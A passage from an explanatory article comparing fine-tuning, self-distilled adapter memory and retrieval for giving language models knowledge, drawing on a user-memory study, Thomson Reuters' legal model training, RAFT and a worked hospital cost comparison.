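Age matters too, according to *Route to Remember* (Fang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team mostly at Amazon that tested an assistant's long-term memory for facts about its users. Each user had more than 100 conversations with the assistant, totalling about a million tokens. The researchers asked 1,438 questions about eight users, asking each one as soon as the conversations contained the answer, and used Qwen3.5-9B for every method.

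To train memories into the weights, they gave each user a LoRA adapter and updated it after every conversation using self-distillation. A student without the notes writes the answers, and a teacher with the notes supplies the probabilities. O'Neill and colleagues had also tried this form of self-distillation.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the questions were new.

| Memory method | All questions | Questions about facts never recorded |
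|---|---|---|
| Retrieval of five notes | 47.8% | 89.1% |
| As many notes as fit in the prompt | 51.9% | 70.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.9% | 88.8% |
| Self-distillation | 59.9% | 81.7% |
| Self-distillation checked against notes | 66.1% | 99.4% |

Self-distillation did best of the single methods on recent material, but retrieval overtook it after about 20 conversations. When the researchers repeated the questions 80 conversations after first asking them, self-distillation's accuracy had fallen to 32.4%, while retrieval still scored 40.1%. Later updates to the adapter overwrite earlier facts, whereas a search can find an old note as easily as a new one.

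Ordinary fine-tuning did far worse than self-distillation with the same training data. The fine-tuned model answered only 9.0% of basic factual questions correctly but did well when the right response was to decline, so it seems to have learned mainly to decline. But O'Neill and colleagues found that training directly on varied examples worked better than distillation for twenty invented facts. The best training method evidently depends on the material and the set-up.

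The advantage of trained-in memory over notes in the prompt also shrank as the model grew, from 9.4 points at four billion weights to 8.0 at nine billion and 1.2 at 27 billion. On a second benchmark, LoCoMo, self-distillation scored 46.9% and the notes 46.4%. A frontier model might therefore gain nothing from having recent memories in its weights.

The adapter also sometimes invented answers about things the user had never mentioned, such as a specific figure for a salary. A retrieval system has an advantage here, because a model can check whether any of the retrieved notes mention a salary.

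Fang and colleagues combined the two methods by using the notes to check the adapter's answers. The software searches the notes using both the question and the adapter's answer. It keeps the answer if the notes support it; otherwise, the base model writes a new one from the notes. This raised overall accuracy to 66.1%, but lowered accuracy on questions about conflicting memories from 76.0% to 66.1%.

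### What Thomson Reuters trained

The comparisons so far used small models or old ones. In August 2026 Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, published results for a much larger model. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, started from Qwen3.5-397B, an open model with 397 billion weights, and trained all of the weights in several stages:

1. They changed how the model answers politically and historically contested questions.
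2. They continued pretraining on 200 billion tokens, made up in roughly equal parts of the company's documents, synthetic text based on them, and general text. They then blended the new weights with the old ones to recover abilities that the model had lost.
3. They trained it on pairs of better and worse answers.
4. They used reinforcement learning on practical tasks, including legal research with search tools.

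The table compares the resulting model, Thomson-1.0-Large, with the model it started from and two leading models of the time. On benchmarks that included tools, every model had the same tools.

| Legal tasks | Qwen3.5-397B | Thomson | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten categories | 73.3 | 78.4 | 78.3 | 76.5 |
| Long tasks for legal agents | 70.6 | 85.7 | 86.9 | 76.1 |
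| Summarising | 82.5 | 90.0 | 88.3 | 86.3 |
| Legal reasoning | 66.5 | 73.2 | 75.2 | 68.4 |
| Answering from supplied documents | 74.1 | 79.7 | 78.9 | 78.6 |
| Long research reports | 87.3 | 88.9 | 90.8 | 85.9 |

Training therefore raised the open model's scores on legal work by about five points on average, bringing it level with Claude Opus 4.8. Thomson Reuters wrote many of the tests, but the model also improved on seven open legal benchmarks, where its average rose from 63.2 to 69.6. Its coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9.

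The results don't show how much of the gain came from legal knowledge. The largest improvement was on long agent tasks, which depend heavily on planning and tool use. Chen and colleagues report that the best models with continued pretraining did better on the target subjects than models with only the later training stages, but they give the difference on a standardised scale that does not convert to percentage points.

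Chen and colleagues compared training with extra computation when answering. They had the original Qwen model write three answers to each question and combine them into one, which raised its average on four groups of tests by 6.1 points, to 71.2. Thomson scored 71.9 with a single answer, using about a quarter of the computation per question. When Thomson also combined several answers, its score rose by 2.0 points.

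Thomson still benefited greatly from retrieval. In a blind test, legal experts compared the complete system with a version that could search Reuters news but not legal databases. They preferred the complete system on 57% of legal questions and the reduced version on 24%. The two versions may also have had different instructions, but the legal databases were clearly still useful after 200 billion tokens of further training.

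In a separate test, experts preferred Thomson to each of five rival systems on 54% to 64% of legal questions. Thomson could search licensed legal databases, while the rivals could search only the web, so this result is stronger evidence for the value of good sources than for the value of training.

### Training a model to use retrieved text

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to use documents instead of memorising them. *RAFT* (2024), short for retrieval-augmented fine-tuning, is the best-known method. Each training example contains a question, several passages, and a worked answer that quotes the relevant passage and ignores the distractors. Some examples omit the relevant passage but still require the right answer, so the model also memorises some of the material.

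A hospital could build a training example from this year's protocol, last year's protocol and the published guideline, with an answer that quotes the current rule. The model would learn to look for the current rule, and staff could still change the dose by replacing a file. If an example lacks the relevant passage, it would be safer to train the model to reply that the documents do not contain the answer. Fang and colleagues found that whether their model declined to answer depended entirely on such examples. Without them, accuracy on questions about unrecorded facts fell from 88% to 1%.

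Newer systems use reinforcement learning for the same purpose. During Thomson's training, the software checked whether each cited source existed and whether it supported the claim. It also discouraged repeated citation of one source, so a report that cited the same case twice and nothing else would score 0.71 for variety instead of 1. The main score for factual support was an average over all the claims in the report:

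factuality = (supported claims + ½ · partly supported claims) / all claims

During training of the smaller Thomson model, the share of claims supported by their cited sources rose from about 47% to 65%, and the share with no citation fell from 13% to about 1%. The share that contradicted their sources hardly changed.

The larger model's final results were less impressive. Its legal research reports scored 0.83 for factual support, slightly below the original Qwen model's 0.85, but they covered more of the necessary points, scoring 0.87 for completeness against 0.82. Factual support had dropped to 0.71 after the first training stage, which changed the model's answers on contested topics, so the later stages mostly repaired that loss.

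### Which method suits which need?

Accuracy on a benchmark is only one consideration. The table lists some practical needs and the method that usually suits each.

| Need | Usual choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that change | Retrieval | Staff can replace a document without retraining the model |
| Citations | Retrieval | The software knows which passages it supplied |
| Access rights | Retrieval | The search can leave out documents that a user may not open |
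| Deletion | Retrieval | Staff can remove a document and its index entries |
| Style and format | Fine-tuning | The model learns a format quickly and needs no reminder in each prompt |
| A procedure | Written instructions in the prompt | Staff can test and correct them directly |
| Fast answers | Fine-tuning, if the alternative is a very long prompt | The model has less text to process |

Access rights and deletion are the hardest needs to meet through training. Once a model has learned from confidential personnel files, any user might be able to draw out their contents. An organisation could train a separate adapter for each group of users, but it would have to maintain them all. To delete a file from an adapter, it would usually have to retrain from an earlier copy. Retrieval does not remove every risk, since copies of a deleted document may survive in caches, logs and saved answers.

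For procedures, written instructions are a good first choice because they improved results in SkillsBench. Training becomes more attractive when a model uses a procedure constantly and software or experts can grade many attempts, as in Thomson Reuters' work on legal research.

In the memory study, trained-in memory took far less computing time than putting the full history in each prompt, but no less than retrieval, even though it used about a fifth as many input tokens as retrieval. The whole set of questions took about 1.0 GPU-hour with trained-in memory, 0.9 with retrieval and more than 22 with the full history in each prompt.

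A system can also use different methods for different needs. The hospital could fine-tune a model to write answers in its standard format, retrieve the current dosing protocol, and put the steps for checking a prescription in the prompt.

### When does training pay for itself?

Training costs money in advance, while text in the prompt costs money with every query. Fang and colleagues measured this trade-off in tokens. Writing memories into the weights took about 150 million tokens of preparation. After about 600 queries, this approach had used fewer tokens in total than putting the full history in each prompt. It took 57 million more tokens of preparation than retrieval and saved only about 310 per query, so it would need roughly 180,000 queries to make up the difference. These figures leave out the computation used for the training itself.

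The same calculation works in money:

queries needed = cost of one round of training / (tokens saved per query × price per token)

Thomson's final training run cost less than $450,000 for about 88,000 GPU-hours, or at most $5.12 an hour. Continued pretraining used about 36,300 of those hours to process 200 billion tokens, which at that rate comes to about 93 cents per million tokens. The whole project cost about $40 million, including staff, experts and experiments, although much of that work is reusable.

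Suppose the hospital trains a model on 700 million tokens of text generated from its protocols, mixed with the same amount of general text. At Thomson's rate, this training would cost about $1,300. Generating the text, having pharmacists check it and testing the model would cost much more, so assume a complete round costs $10,000. Assume also that input tokens cost $2 per million, and that cached tokens, which the provider has already processed for an earlier prompt, cost a tenth of that.

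| Text in each prompt | Tokens | Cost per query | Queries needed to repay one round of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages | 5,000 | $0.01 | 1,000,000 |
| One department's protocols, without caching | 100,000 | $0.20 | 50,000 |
| One department's protocols, with caching | 100,000 | $0.02 | 500,000 |

If 1,000 doctors and nurses each ask five questions a day, the hospital has about 150,000 queries a month. If it retrains every month because the protocols change, training is cheaper than sending a department's protocols without caching, but more expensive than either caching them or using retrieval. If the protocols stayed the same for a year, the cost of training would be spread over about 1.8 million queries, and training would be the cheapest of these options.

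Caching helps only if many prompts begin with exactly the same text and arrive before the stored results expire. It works well for a department's fixed set of protocols and poorly for retrieved passages, which differ from one question to the next.

The table is also based on the assumption that running the trained model costs no more than running the original. If the hospital had to rent its own server with eight GPUs at $5.12 an hour each, it would pay about $29,500 a month. At 150,000 queries a month, retrieval would add only $1,500 in input tokens, and sending cached protocols would add $3,000. Even sending the protocols without caching would add $30,000, which is less than the combined cost of the server and monthly retraining.

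These figures compare only cost, as if all the answers were equally accurate. They apply only if the trained model no longer needs the protocols in its prompt. If it still has to retrieve the protocol to cite the current dose, training doesn't remove that text from the prompt, and only better answers could justify the cost of training.
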